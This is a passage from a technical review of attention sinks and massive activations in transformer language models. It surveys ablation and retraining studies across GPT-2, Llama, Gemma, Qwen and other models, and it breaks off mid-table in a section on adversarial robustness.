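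Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks to test whether the tokens' meaning mattered. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original words, and they concluded that the model relies on the position of these tokens. But earlier studies cited by Gu and colleagues had found that line breaks and full stops can act as sinks in the middle of a text, so the swap may have replaced one good sink with another. Gu and colleagues' test with random tokens is more convincing. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average, over texts of 64 tokens. By this measure, 92% of the heads in Llama 2 7B had a sink on natural text, and 90% had one on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

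The damage from losing the sink varied widely between models. When Xiao and colleagues kept only recent tokens in the cache, perplexity rose to 3,360 in Llama 2 7B and 460 in MPT 7B, but only to 22 in Pythia 12B and 18 in Falcon 7B. Keeping the first four tokens as well brought perplexity down to between 9 and 15 in all four models. Researchers who tested only Falcon or Pythia would have seen a modest loss of quality and missed the total failure in Llama 2.

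According to Xiao and colleagues, heads use the first token as a sink because, in a model that reads from left to right, it is the only token that every position can attend to. In BERT, all positions can attend to each other, so being first is no advantage. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT's heads attend to separators because every input contains them and training never masks them.

Llama 2 needed four tokens for full recovery, perhaps because its training texts had no consistent first token. Its developers inserted the start marker before cutting the text into chunks, so most chunks began with a random token. Xiao and colleagues tested this idea by training three models of 160 million parameters on the Pythia recipe. The ordinary model needed the first two tokens in its cache to reach its best perplexity of about 18. The second model was trained with an extra learned token at the start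 of every text, and it needed only that token. The third used off-by-one softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator. This reduced the need for a sink but didn't remove it, since the model's perplexity was 19.9 with one ordinary first token in the cache and reached 18.0 only with four.

### How GPT-2 small builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to specific parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector b, the query bias, to every query. If W is the matrix that turns a token's vector xⱼ into its key, each score therefore includes a term

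b · (W xⱼ)

which depends on the token that receives attention and is identical for every token that attends. For the first position this term is exceptionally large. The first layer's MLP transforms that position's vector into one with huge values on a few coordinates, and in most later layers the key matrix turns those coordinates into a key that lines up with b.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed one component at a time and tested each change on 300 texts (film reviews, maths problems and code), all cut to 40 tokens. In the layers where sinks are strong, they measured how much the tokens in the second half of each text attended to the first position.

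| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56.1% |
| First position's vector replaced with the second's | 1.7% |
| MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 3.5% |
| Query bias removed in every layer | 25.1% |
| All MLPs skipped | 28.3% |
| Three key coordinates with the huge values set to zero | 36.7% |
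| Three random key coordinates set to zero | 56.3% |

Erasing the first token's word had no effect on the sink, but erasing its position removed the sink almost completely. The account of the later steps is less complete, because the first position still received several times as much attention as an even split would give it when the query bias was removed. Part of the sink must therefore come from something other than that bias.

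None of these components is necessary for sinks in general. Llama 2 has no query bias and adds no position vectors, yet its sinks are stronger than GPT-2's. Gu and colleagues found that when a text repeats a single token, 62% of heads in GPT-2 XL keep their sink, while none do in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. With a rotary scheme, the copies have identical vectors in the residual stream at every layer, so the model can't distinguish the first one and the attention is spread across all of them. GPT-2's position vectors still mark the first copy. All these models have sinks, but the circuit that Ran-Milo and colleagues found is specific to GPT-2 and models built like it.

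### Training choices that create or remove sinks

Gu and colleagues trained their own models to find out what causes sinks, varying one choice at a time from a standard version. That version was a small Llama-style network of about 60 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens from the Pile. Sinks appeared in it between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, and 18% of its heads had one at the end of training.

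| Version | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (softmax, rotary scheme, weight decay 0.1) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| No weight decay | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay 5 | 0.01% | 5.24 |
| No position scheme | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Learned position vectors, as in GPT-2 | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| Normalization after each block | 13.5% | not given |
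| Learned extra key with a zero value vector | 0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid attention, weights not normalized | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid attention, weights normalized to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |

Most of the training recipe affects only how many heads have a sink. Smaller learning rates produced fewer sinks, and stronger weight decay produced more, until it was so strong that the model hardly learned. Sinks disappeared when Gu and colleagues cut the training data enough, even with the same number of steps, or restricted attention to a short window of recent tokens.

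The training data influenced where the sink formed. When Gu and colleagues put one fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink moved there. When they filled the first two positions with random tokens, it moved to the second position.

Only changes to the attention operation removed sinks without raising the loss. Sigmoid attention converts each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Sinks disappeared with sigmoid attention and returned when Gu and colleagues forced the weights to sum to one. This comparison is the study's clearest evidence because it separates the sum constraint from softmax's other properties. The effect held at 1 billion parameters, where 45% of heads had a sink with softmax and 2.5% with unnormalized sigmoid attention. At that size, the sigmoid model's loss was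 slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

Heads evidently tend to send spare attention to a target that adds nothing to their output, as the no-op explanation predicts. When Gu and colleagues gave every head the learned extra key with a value vector of zero, 73% of heads had a sink on that key and none had one on the first token. They then made the value vector longer, so that attending to the extra key changed the head's output. At the greatest length they tried, almost no heads had a sink on the extra key, and in some versions a quarter of heads had one on the first token again.

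### Gates and other built-in substitutes

A model can also keep softmax and have a separate off-switch. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token:

output′ = output ⊙ sigmoid(x W)

Here x is the current token's normalized vector, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. They tried many variants on models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for any one token.

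| Gate | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| On each head's output, one number per coordinate | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| On each head's output, one number per head | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| On the output, with all heads sharing the same gate | 30.1% | 5.80 |
| On the value vectors, before attention combines them | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
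| On the output, restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The sink nearly disappears only if each head has its own gate, and that gate depends on the current token and can close completely. A gate that never goes below one half barely reduces the sink. A gate on the value vectors can remove a token's contribution, but it does so for every later position, so it can't turn the head off at one position and on at the next.

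The value gate also removed most of the model's extremely large hidden values but left much of the sink in place. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) likewise separated the two by changing the normalization.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models build a substitute for the first token into softmax. Each head has a learned number b, and the denominator becomes exp(b) + Σₘ exp(sₘ). Off-by-one softmax is the case b = 0. With b = 10 and 1,000 tokens at a score of 0, the weights sum to about 4%, so a head can give tokens little total weight by default, without pushing their scores down. That may avoid the partial failure that Xiao and colleagues saw when the extra term in the denominator was fixed at 1. The closest controlled evidence is Gu and colleagues' learned extra key, which took over the first token's role entirely. Unlike b, which is constant for each head, the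 extra key's score varies with the query.

Whether sinks do harm depends on whether the model has another way to turn its heads off, such as gates. On texts of up to 32,000 tokens, the length on which Qiu and colleagues had trained their smaller models, the gated and ungated versions scored almost the same on a long-text test (79.8 and 79.5). After they stretched both to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the rotary scheme, the gated version scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt badly to this adjustment, but they have no worked-out theory of why. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from weakening the sink somewhat in models already trained with sinks, and advises against eliminating it. The two findings are compatible because a softmax model already trained without gates has only the sink to turn its heads off.

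### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments show that training with softmax attention tends to produce sinks, but they don't rule out a softmax model that does equally well without them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that no such model exists for one kind of task.

The input begins with a fixed start marker. The content of each later token is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, and exactly one of these tokens carries a trigger flag. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the start marker, up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero. Heads in real models can behave much like this. Ran-Milo cites a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker, and one in Llama 2 7B that is active on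 computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

For a single softmax attention layer, the theorem is as follows. For any ε > 0 and δ > 0 there is an η > 0 such that, if the model's worst error on any input is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ

aᵢ₁ ≥ 1 − ε at every non-trigger position i

A model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put almost all its attention on the start marker whenever it has nothing to do.

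The proof depends on one matrix, V, which converts a token into its contribution to the output. At the first position the start marker can attend only to itself, and the output must be zero, so V has to map the start marker to nearly zero. At a second position without the trigger, the output a₂₁Vx₁ + a₂₂Vx₂ must also be zero. The first term is tiny, so the second must be too, which means that either the weight a₂₂ is small or V erases the token x₂. Adding tokens can only lower a given softmax weight, which lets Ran-Milo extend the argument to longer inputs. If the model kept a noticeable weight on ordinary tokens, V would have to erase a whole range of them, including pairs that differ only in their content. But at the trigger the model must pass on that content through the same V. V can't both erase the content and pass it on, so the weight has to go to the start marker.

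The guarantee is weaker for models with several layers. With high probability, at least one layer has a near-total sink at some non-trigger position, but the theorem does not identify which. Ran-Milo also constructed an attention layer that solves the task exactly with no weight on the start marker. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not require the weights to sum to one.

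The theorem is narrower than the title suggests. The "transformers" in the proof are stacks of single-head attention layers without MLPs, normalization or a residual stream. The proof does not rule out that a later MLP in a full model might correct the output of a head that never fully switches off. Ran-Milo also trained small models with a residual stream and several heads. These developed sinks too, though one head in a network of four layers and four heads had none.

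The proof also requires the error to be tiny even on the worst possible input, whereas language models minimise average loss and tolerate many small errors. It assumes a fixed start marker, but Shi and colleagues point out that Qwen3 4B has none, so the theorem does not directly apply to its inputs. Finally, the proof requires the sum of the attention weights to stay above some fixed positive amount. Off-by-one softmax and unnormalized sigmoid attention do not meet this condition, and the proof does not cover models with output gates.

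### Reading an attention map

Sinks occur generally in left-to-right models with softmax attention. Gu and colleagues found them in the GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, including a Pythia model with only 14 million parameters, and in both the base and chat versions of Llama and Mistral. BERT's separator tokens appear to serve the same function. But sinks depend on the architecture, since models with output gates or unnormalized attention have almost none. The number of heads with a sink also depends on the training recipe.

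The early suspicion that these heads are idle was therefore right, and attention to a sink is poor evidence that the token matters to the text. Misreading is most likely when the input has no start marker, the default with GPT-2's tokenizer, because the sink then falls on a real word. In "She often sings", every idle head will seem to link the verb to its subject. Adding a start marker, or testing sentences in which the subject comes later, shows whether a head attends to the subject or just to the first token.

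Removing the first token from the attention map and rescaling the rest creates a different error. If a head puts 97% of its weight on the sink, rescaling the remaining 3% makes it look like a strong preference. To avoid this, Vig and Belinkov skipped every position that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token when they measured how widely each head spread its attention.

A better correction is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it brings in, so that a sink with a tiny value vector counts for little. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, reports that this lowers the apparent importance of the special tokens. Even after this correction, the attention maps of most heads that matter for BERT's performance show no pattern that anyone can interpret. The weight on the sink is also informative, because it shows when a head is off. Researchers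 used this to find the apostrophe head in Gemma, by comparing the inputs that turn it on.

Idle heads are harder to spot in gated models. The softmax weights still sum to one when the gate is closed, so a head can have a varied and plausible attention map even though the gate discards its output. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the average gate value was 0.12. Attention maps from such models should be shown with the gate values, because most of what the maps show may never reach the residual stream.

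## Massive activations: a few very large values in the hidden state

GPT-2 small's attention sink comes from huge values on a few coordinates of the first position's vector. Most of the other standard models have such values too. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave them their name. A *massive activation* is a single number in the hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer) whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in that hidden state.

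For a short sentence, the hidden state of Llama 2 7B contains about 40,000 numbers with a median magnitude of 0.2. At most four of them are massive. In one example, they were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. In Llama 2 70B, the largest exceed 15,000. Massive activations are different from outlier dimensions, which are coordinates that are large at many tokens. By a standard criterion, Llama 2 7B has 10 outlier dimensions and Llama 2 13B has 25, and none of them contains a massive activation.

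Engineers often store activations as 8-bit integers with one shared scale, and massive activations make that scale too coarse for typical values. If the scale has to reach 2,600, each of its 127 positive steps covers about 20, so a typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loss of resolution as a main practical drawback. Interpretability researchers want to know whether a trained transformer needs these values or whether they are a side effect of how engineers usually build transformers.

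### Where the values appear

Mingjie Sun and colleagues examined about two dozen language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 70B. In most of them, the very large values appear early, stay nearly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. In Llama 2 7B, they appear abruptly in layer 2 and last until layer 30. They occur at the same coordinates for every input, but which tokens have them varies by model.

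| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 2,622 | 1,264 | 7,100 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Coordinates | 1415 and 2533 | 2100 and 4743 | 2070 and 3398 |
| Tokens | The first, and the first full stop or line break | The first only | The first, punctuation, and words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 follows the pattern of Llama 2 13B. Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B are closer to Mixtral, and Llama 2 70B also has massive activations on the token "2" in some dates. So a rule based on Llama 2 7B about which tokens have massive activations would fail on the 13B and 70B models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, later found massive activations on meaningful words, such as "polished" and "cold", in Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models.

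The coordinate numbers are quirks of individual models because the order of coordinates is arbitrary, so two models that share one are probably related. Mixtral and Mistral 7B both have massive activations at coordinate 2070, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues took as a sign that Mixtral had started from Mistral's parameters.

### A constant stored in the first token

Mingjie Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations work as biases, constants that a layer adds whatever its input, like the b in y = Wx + b. The largest value varied little across 100 texts. It averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141 in Llama 2 7B, and −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15 in the 13B model.

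They then changed the values at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the network run as usual.

| Change | Llama 2 7B: perplexity | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 13B: perplexity | Llama 2 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

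The perplexities are for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the accuracy is an average over five question-answering and reasoning tests. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Llama 2 therefore depends on these few numbers, but not for information about the particular text, since a fixed average works just as well.

The constant reaches the other tokens through attention. Let C be the set of tokens with massive activations. A head's output at position *k* splits into two sums:

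outputₖ = Σ_{i in C} aₖᵢ vᵢ + Σ_{i not in C} aₖᵢ vᵢ

In Llama 2 7B, the first sum is nearly the same across positions and texts, so attention in effect adds a constant vector. When an idle head's sink has a value vector of zero, this constant is zero.

If the model uses these tokens to create a bias, giving it one directly should make the massive activations unnecessary. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested this by retraining GPT-2 small on about 2 billion tokens with an extra learned key k′ and value v′ in every head. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the ordinary one. Three weaker substitutes did not remove them: off-by-one softmax, an extra coordinate in the queries and keys, and an extra value vector without a key. Neither did a learned sink token at the start of every text.

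The evidence that massive activations exist comes from many models. The evidence that a model collapses without them came from only two sizes of Llama 2, and the evidence that added keys and values remove them came from only GPT-2 small. Mingjie Sun and colleagues acknowledged the second restriction and attributed it to limited computing resources. A reader could still easily combine the last two findings into one account of language models in general.

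### The same tests on eighteen models

Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing and averaging tests on 18 models. They included the beginning-of-sequence token in their main tests because most models normally run with one. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had left it out. The table gives WikiText perplexity for 12 of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
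| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.76 | None to remove |

Of the 17 models that had massive activations, six collapsed, three got much worse, and the perplexity of the other eight rose by at most 11%. Llama 2 does collapse, but most of the models do not. GPT-2, the model in which the remedy worked, barely depends on these values.

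Setting the values to their average was harmless in every model. For Llama and Mistral, this confirms that the values act as a constant. It shows very little for OPT and GPT-2, because setting the values to zero was also harmless in those models.

Model size doesn't explain how much damage zeroing these values does. Within the Gemma 3 family, perplexity rose 4% at 1 billion parameters, 25-fold at 4 billion and less than 1% at 12 billion. Owen and colleagues found no reliable indicator of the damage, only a weak tendency for it to be worst in models where the values rise sharply, stay flat and then fall sharply, as in Llama 2 7B. In Falcon 2 11B, the values grow in several steps, and zeroing them does little damage. Part of this difference may come from the test, which changes only one layer. If later layers add to the value again, they restore much of the constant that zeroing removed.

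Whether a model has massive activations can also depend on the start token. Without it, Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models had none, but they also performed badly. The perplexity of Gemma 2 9B rose from 6.38 to 122.60. Researchers who leave out the start token could wrongly conclude that these models lack massive activations, when the real problem is that the input is unlike anything the models normally see.

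Owen and colleagues found problems with the remedy as well as the claim of collapse. They trained GPT-2 small on 50 billion tokens and a 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion, each with and without the extra keys and values. In GPT-2, the largest activations again shrank, but the model did worse throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. Mingjie Sun and colleagues had compared their models only on next-token prediction, which doesn't reveal such a problem. In the Llama-style model, the largest activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512 with the extra keys and values, and average accuracy on seven tests fell from 50.3% to 49.6%.

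The definition can be awkward to apply, as in the Llama result. The median activation rose from 0.8 to 3.1, so on the published figures the largest value was only about 490 times the median and no longer counted as massive. Owen and colleagues sensibly recorded a failure anyway, because the value itself had not shrunk.

### How a feed-forward block produces the values

A different group, Shangwen Sun and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how these values arise, based mainly on Llama 2 7B. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so this model has 64 blocks. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, creates the massive activations. Block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

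Llama's feed-forward block differs from GPT-2's. It expands the normalized vector h in two ways, multiplies the results coordinate by coordinate, and projects the product back down:

y = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. For the tokens that acquire massive activations, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged in Llama 2 7B. The block then multiplies one linear function of h by another, so each output coordinate is a quadratic function of the input:

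yₖ ≈ hᵀ Sₖ h

where the weights determine the matrix Sₖ. For the few affected coordinates, Sₖ has one eigenvalue λₖ much larger than the rest. If s is the matching direction, a vector of length one, then

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Ignoring its learned scale, normalization gives h a length of about 64, the square root of the 4,096 coordinates in Llama 2 7B's hidden state. If an ordinary token's vector has a cosine of 0.05 with s, (s · h)² is 4,096 × 0.0025, or about 10. For a token with a cosine of 0.9, it is about 3,300. The second token's cosine is 18 times larger, and its output is more than 300 times larger.

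The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. The four values from Llama 2 7B fit this well, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477.

After the block adds these values to the residual stream, they stay there, because nothing rescales the stream between blocks. In the middle of the network, the values that blocks add to the affected coordinates are usually 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations.

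Normalization also turns different tokens into nearly the same vector. For example, a token with values of 2,600 and 1,500 on two coordinates and about 0.2 elsewhere has a length of about 3,000. Scaling it to a length of 64 gives roughly 55 and 32 on the two large coordinates and 0.004 on a typical other one, so almost nothing remains of the token's original meaning. Because the two large values have a fixed ratio, a first token and a full stop become nearly identical, and so do their keys. A head can then learn queries that match this predictable key, which makes these tokens attention sinks.

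A later study by Shi and colleagues also traced the massive activations to one layer in Qwen3 4B, the seventh. The feed-forward block in that layer produces most of the increase, but the normalization just before it also enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, because that vector is concentrated on coordinates with large learned scales.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, examined six models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. Only one approximately met the assumption that SiLU leaves its input unchanged. In all six, a single coordinate of the block's normalized input controlled the output. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and about 1 or less at the other tokens.

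To test this, they fed the block random vectors. The block produced massive activations when they moved the largest number in a vector to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They also proved that if one input coordinate x grows while the others stay fixed, the output approaches x² times a constant vector. When x is large, SiLU is close to zero for the units whose inputs x makes negative and close to the identity for those whose inputs x makes positive, so the output grows quadratically even without the assumption. The amplifier therefore seems common to Llama-like models, while the simple formula for it was partly a quirk of Llama 2.

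### Why the first token triggers the amplifier

The amplifier needs an input that points in the right direction, and almost any token provides one when it comes first. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in first position. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 entries developed massive activations, and in the six other models between 98.4% and 99.9% did. The same entries rarely developed them in later positions.

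Since the first token can attend only to itself, every head just passes on its value vector, and the whole attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

Attention(h₁) = Σ over heads of W_O W_V h₁

At later positions, the result also depends on the preceding words. Training can therefore shape the fixed matrix to turn almost any isolated token towards s. This is how Llama 2 can manage without position vectors, whereas GPT-2 small relies on them.

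The few exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings had stayed close to their random starting values, like those of GPT-J's glitch tokens. The fixed matrix apparently does not turn such vectors far enough.

Full stops and line breaks develop massive activations because the model processes them much like a first token. In the early layers, many heads at these positions attend mainly to the token itself, whatever came before. The token is then nearly as isolated from earlier tokens as a first token would be, and the same matrix moves it in the same direction.

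### Retraining a 7B model without them

Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training, changing one design choice at a time to find out which ones matter. The sink ratio is the share of heads with an attention sink, using the same 30% threshold as Gu and colleagues.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
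|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, input normalized for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate computed from the current vector, one per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate computed from the current vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate that is the same for every input, one per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
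| Loss on positions 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| Loss on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss on positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second normalization after each block, before the block's output joins the residual stream, which limits how much any block can add. With this change, the largest activation fell to about a seventh of its former size, the sink ratio hardly changed, and perplexity improved slightly. The second version, which takes its query and key normalization from the Allen Institute's Olmo models, brought the largest activation below 100. OLMo 2 7B has a similar arrangement, which probably explains why Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it.

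DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a squashing function, roughly tanh(αx), applied to each coordinate separately. A huge value on one coordinate therefore no longer shrinks the others, so it can't help turn tokens into a constant vector. Activations stayed small in the model with DynamicTanh, but it had the highest sink ratio in the table. The first token was still a sink, though something other than a huge activation made it stand out. Owen and colleagues had already found a sink without massive activations in their 1B Llama-style model, where DynamicTanh cut the largest activation from 1,416 to 47 and attention to the first token weakened but persisted.

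Massive activations are therefore not necessary for attention sinks, although they help produce them in Llama 2. Adding gates that can turn a head off removed both the massive activations and the sinks. This fits the view that models with the usual design form massive activations in large part because their attention heads need a sink.

The context-length results are harder to interpret. When the training loss counted only predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the sink ratio fell to 13% while the largest activation grew tenfold. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help the model make short-range predictions. But they measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and these models had never trained on predictions at such early positions. The models' heads might still use a sink later in a text. Counting sinks at positions beyond 1,024 would settle this.

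Massive activations don't require the quadratic amplifier either. With GPT-2's simpler type of feed-forward block, the largest activation was 3,369, close to the baseline. It was 688 when a single linear layer replaced the feed-forward block, and 637 with attention layers only. These last two versions can't amplify values as strongly in one step, and instead built them up gradually over many layers.

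Ordinary training settings also affect the size of the values. Without weight decay, the largest activation reached 12,275, but fewer heads had a sink (33.8%) and perplexity was slightly worse. Doubling the training to 200 billion tokens halved the largest activation to 1,848 but raised the sink ratio to 63.3%. A bigger value evidently doesn't mean a stronger sink. Once the massive coordinates dominate the vector, normalization produces almost the same result however large they get.

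Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations are a by-product of normalizing before each block, and that the model uses them but doesn't strictly need them. In their experiments, a 7B model can reach the same perplexity without them, so massive activations depend on the architecture, though nearly all popular models share the one that produces them. A model that has these values can still rely on them, as the collapse of Llama 2 shows. A design that removes them may also shift their function to another part of the model, as seems to have happened with the sinks in the DynamicTanh model.

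### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that massive activations serve a function. The argument starts from a way they could instead be an accident of design. Layers use the residual stream as a scratchpad, and the model also reads its final answer from it. Massive activations might be an improvised way to keep something stable in a stream that every layer can write to. If so, a model with a protected place for its answer should not need them.

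Vemula therefore split the stream in two. Layers can write to and erase from the scratch stream D. They can only add to the answer stream C, through a gate c between 0 and 1:

C ← C + c · P(D)

where P is a learned map. By the end of training, the model computes its output from C alone. Vemula compared this design with a standard model and with one that normalizes queries and keys, at 160 million and 290 million parameters. The table shows the larger size.

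| Stream | Largest coordinate relative to median | Size on first token relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Queries and keys normalized | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Answer stream C | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Answer stream C, with a stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |
| Scratch stream D | 17.8 | 2.63 |

The answer stream also developed an outlier, on the same coordinate as the scratch stream. It was smaller than the standard model's but concentrated on the first token. When a penalty discouraged writing to C, the outlier became more concentrated there. All versions had similar perplexity. Vemula infers that the model rebuilds the feature wherever it reads its answer from, because it relies on that feature.

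The result is evidence against the idea that the stream's double role causes such outliers, but it is weaker evidence about massive activations in general. The first measure averages each coordinate over all tokens, so a value that is huge at only one token barely affects it. In the standard model, the outlier was no larger on the first token than elsewhere, so it looks like an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation. The comparison therefore has no baseline with the feature that the answer stream is supposed to have rebuilt.

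The outlier in C also has a simpler explanation. The model fills C by copying from D through a map initialized to the identity, so a large coordinate in D will tend to appear in C whether or not it is useful there. The design also still normalizes before each block, a choice to which Shangwen Sun and colleagues attribute such outliers. Vemula notes that the models were small, with one seed for each version, and that their outliers were modest in absolute size.

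### Massive activations as brakes on the gradient

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes a more specific function for massive activations. Each block's input is normalized, so increasing a massive activation from 1,000 to 3,000 changes little in what the model computes. But the size matters in training, when gradients flow backwards through the same normalization.

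Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at position *t*. Since that output is a weighted sum of value vectors, the gradient for the value vector at position *s* is

∂L/∂vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

If 2,000 later tokens each place half of their attention on the first token, the first token's value vector receives half the sum of those tokens' gradients. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. In the models they measured, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

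On its way back to the residual stream, the gradient passes through normalization, which multiplies its size by at most

max |γ| / rms(x)

where γ is the learned scale and rms(x) is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates. A larger vector therefore passes back a smaller gradient. In the example with values of 2,600 and 1,500, the root mean square is about 47. For an ordinary token it might be 0.5, and the limit on the gradient would be nearly 100 times higher. On this account, training enlarges the first token's vector because that damps the excess gradient.

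Chen and colleagues tested the idea by damping the gradient in another way. They multiplied each value vector v by ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C), with a learned constant C for each head. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so they get the strongest damping. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the median excess at the first token fell from about 40-fold to 5.6-fold. In both this model and one with 1 billion parameters, the massive activations shrank considerably but the attention sinks remained.

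This change also shrinks the value vectors in the forward pass, which could have caused the effect by itself. So they trained another 0.3B model with the standard forward computation and damped only the gradient. Massive activations again shrank, and most of the sinks stayed. This control is the best evidence for the account, because the model could still compute everything the standard model can, and damping the gradient was enough to suppress the massive activations.

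The experiment shows that gradients at the sink influence how large the values become. It is less clear whether the values are useful as brakes, because the altered models had another brake and trained normally. Chen and colleagues tested only Llama-like models and ran the backward-only control only at the smaller size. They don't rule out other influences such as the optimizer or the data.

The account is easier to reconcile with the 7B retraining experiments than the label "functional" suggests. Both groups find that sinks can persist without massive activations. The models trained only on late positions had huge values and apparently few sinks, but Chen and colleagues would still expect large values if the models' heads use a sink at late positions, where all their gradients come from. The collapse of Llama 2 also fits, because a value that first grew in response to gradients can become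 indispensable once later layers have learned to use the constant it provides.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

A third proposed function concerns robustness. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, link the values to resistance against small input changes designed to alter a prediction. A unit with weights w and offset b switches on or off at the boundary w · x + b = 0, and the distance of an input x from that boundary is

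|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

If one coordinate of x is very large, and w's entry for that coordinate isn't close to zero, x is far from the unit's boundary. A small change to the input then rarely moves x across a boundary, so the network behaves almost linearly around that input.

In several networks, Fahradyan and colleagues saw large activations and robustness grow together late in training. They then zeroed the largest activations in trained models and measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack.

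| Model and change | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | 63.5% | 59.4% |
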